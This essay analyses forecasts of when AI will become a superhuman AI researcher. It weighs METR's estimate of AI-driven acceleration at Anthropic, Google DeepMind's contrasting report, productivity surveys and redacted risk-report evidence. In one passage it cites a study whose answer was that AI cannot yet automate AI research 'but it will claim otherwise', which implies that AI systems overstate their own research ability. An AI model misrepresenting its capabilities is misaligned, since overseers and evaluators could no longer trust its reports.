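The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The productivity figures could be too high, which would push the date from the method that uses them too early.

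Each additional point on the capabilities index seems to speed up research more than the last one did, and the fourth method extrapolates from this trend. The date it gives depends on when automation began to help. If the staff estimates are right, automation was already helping a year ago, and the trend points to December. If automation contributed nothing until a year ago, its contribution must have grown faster since, and the trend points to July. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep improving its own software fast enough to set off runaway progress without more computer chips. On that assumption, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year.

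The detailed model is the one the group used in August. Lifland and colleagues kept its range of possible inputs but included only the simulated futures in which AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the remaining runs.

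All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of one before 2029 was only 50 per cent. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

These methods rely on much of the same evidence. Several extend data from Anthropic. The filtered model assumes METR's central estimate is correct, so its filter has kept the wrong futures if the true AI-driven acceleration is 1.3.

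The August model gives a reason to suspect this, because even with Kokotajlo's settings it gave an acceleration this high a chance of under 4 per cent. Someone who started at 4 per cent would need evidence 24 times as likely under a high acceleration as under a lower one to consider the two equally likely. Evidence only five times as likely would raise the chance to 17 per cent. METR's own range is so wide that its report could easily be the weaker kind of evidence. If the August model was wrong and its 4 per cent deserves little weight, the dates that come from filtering the same model deserve less weight too.

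### Why a faster pace means more than faster workers

AI would have to make researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues point out. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and extra labour brings diminishing returns when computing power stays the same. Part of AI progress also comes from buying more chips, which more productive researchers do little to speed up in the short run.

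A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose that progress in software rises with the square root of research labour, so that four times the labour doubles the pace. On the growth rates from Epoch AI that the retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's report used, software accounted for about 46 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and more computing power for the rest. If AI multiplies research labour by m and leaves the growth in computing power alone:

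overall pace = 0.54 + 0.46 × √m

Making researchers 1.7 times as productive raises the overall pace of research by only about 14 per cent. To raise the overall pace to 1.7 times what it was, AI would have to multiply research labour by more than six. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI had made the company's engineers four times as fast. If that were true of all their research work, the overall pace would be about 1.5 times what it was.

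In Thomas Kwa's simplified model, a sixfold increase in labour means AI already does about five sixths of research tasks. Nobody has measured the square-root assumption, and weaker returns to labour would require even more automation. So if METR's estimate is right, AI must already be doing a great deal of useful research. Anyone who doubts that AI could have multiplied Anthropic's research labour sixfold has reason to doubt that it caused so much acceleration.

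### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave a very different account from Anthropic's. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

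In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. He meant AI helping to build its successors. His statement and the October report could both be true. AI could be helping with a large part of the work while overall progress continues at its old rate, because improvements are getting harder to find. Things may also have changed in the weeks between. But an outsider who read only one of the two statements would get the wrong idea of what the company thinks.

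The October figures count against the view that AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Google DeepMind has strong models and plenty of computing power, so similar help from AI should have sped up its progress too. Anthropic may have better coding models or have reorganised its research around them sooner. Otherwise, something specific to Anthropic, such as a good new training method, could explain more of its acceleration than METR guessed.

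### What people report about their own productivity

Much of the evidence about AI's contribution comes from people's own estimates of how much it helps them, and people are not very good at judging this. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value. Someone may now make ten charts in the time one used to take, for example, but the other nine may not be worth much.

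In response to identically worded questions, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, but METR gave tentative reasons to doubt figures this large.

Experiments have given lower numbers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan dismissed Anthropic's report that its heaviest AI users felt twice as productive, saying that people in METR's study had tended to overestimate how much AI helped them.

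METR's newer data suggest that more recent models do speed programmers up considerably. But the experiment no longer measures the speedup well. The study lost programmers who expected AI to help them, and participants held back tasks they expected it to help with, so the measured gain is too small. Many programmers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on a single task is a poor measure of their total output. The true speedup is probably somewhere in the wide range between the trial results and the higher self-reports.

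In May, METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic's February risk report had used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions offered too few possible answers, and that the results were unreliable because of how the questions were framed and because people judge their own gains from AI poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

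METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. Six months later, METR was estimating such a speed-up.

### Responses to the November forecasts

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious because measurements of past growth are noisy, and when growth drives further growth, a small change in how fast it accelerates can shift the date a lot.

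Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In August, Patel had pressed Greenblatt on whether AI research would need new ways of thinking, so his change of view suggests that the evidence can persuade people who had serious doubts. But Patel, Lifland's group and Paul Christiano all had the same METR report when they revised their forecasts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

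Some sceptics, such as Tadepalli, accept the acceleration but doubt that it will carry over to other kinds of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that AI was still weak at research even within machine learning, and answered its title question "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. The human method teaches a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15 per cent of its performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

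That result fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. AI can greatly speed up a research team even if it can't replace it. A team whose AI does five sixths of the tasks still depends on people for the rest, which may be the hardest, such as deciding which idea is worth months of work. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life", suggesting that important independent contributions could come soon. Owen and Bye tested only one discovery, so their result is weak evidence about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

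### Evidence that only insiders can see

People inside the leading companies can better judge whether AI is speeding up AI research because they know how good the unreleased models are, how much computing power went into each, and which ideas came from AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of a factor just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

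The difference mattered because Anthropic had committed to an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Readers of the public version could not have worked out that the models might have crossed it.

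According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to check whether AI caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

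METR disclosed some possible sources of its own bias. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's interests are less clear. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and that its head, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could help sell the shares and also strengthen the case for slowing down. But METR decided its own methods and conclusions, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

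Outsiders therefore have to judge how far to trust METR, with little chance of checking its reasoning. Shifting their estimates towards earlier dates is sensible, because METR has a good record of careful measurement and saw things nobody outside could. But adopting the insiders' dates outright would mean treating an uncertain judgement about hidden data like a published result. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let a second group see the evidence.

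### Measurements that could settle the question

Companies have begun to publish some of the relevant figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in November, and Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on test questions that models eventually master, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it would miss any acceleration there.

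Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish what share of their AI research is done by AI, how they allocate their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. The share of research done by AI is the most relevant of these measures, but it could rise a lot without speeding up progress if AI takes over the easy tasks first.

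To tell how much progress comes from better algorithms rather than bigger budgets, outsiders would need to know when each major model, including unreleased ones, was ready for staff to use, how much computing power went into training it, and how it scored on new tests that an independent group keeps secret. If the computing power needed to reach a given score started falling much faster after October 2025, research did speed up. The same figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether this happened mainly at Anthropic or wherever researchers had strong AI to help them.

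An experiment would be the best way to find out how much AI contributed. A company could limit randomly chosen research teams to year-old AI models for two months. Judges would then compare those teams' work with that of other teams, without knowing which teams had used the older models. Assigning whole teams and counting all their work would avoid the problem METR had with programmers holding back tasks. A company competing with others would be reluctant to slow its researchers, but it could learn a good deal from a few small teams.

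Part of the answer will become clear without any new disclosure. The filtered model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, and most of the simpler methods give dates before the end of that year. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the historical rate next autumn, AI will have given research a large but steady boost, and the runaway growth that the earliest dates depend on will not have started on time.
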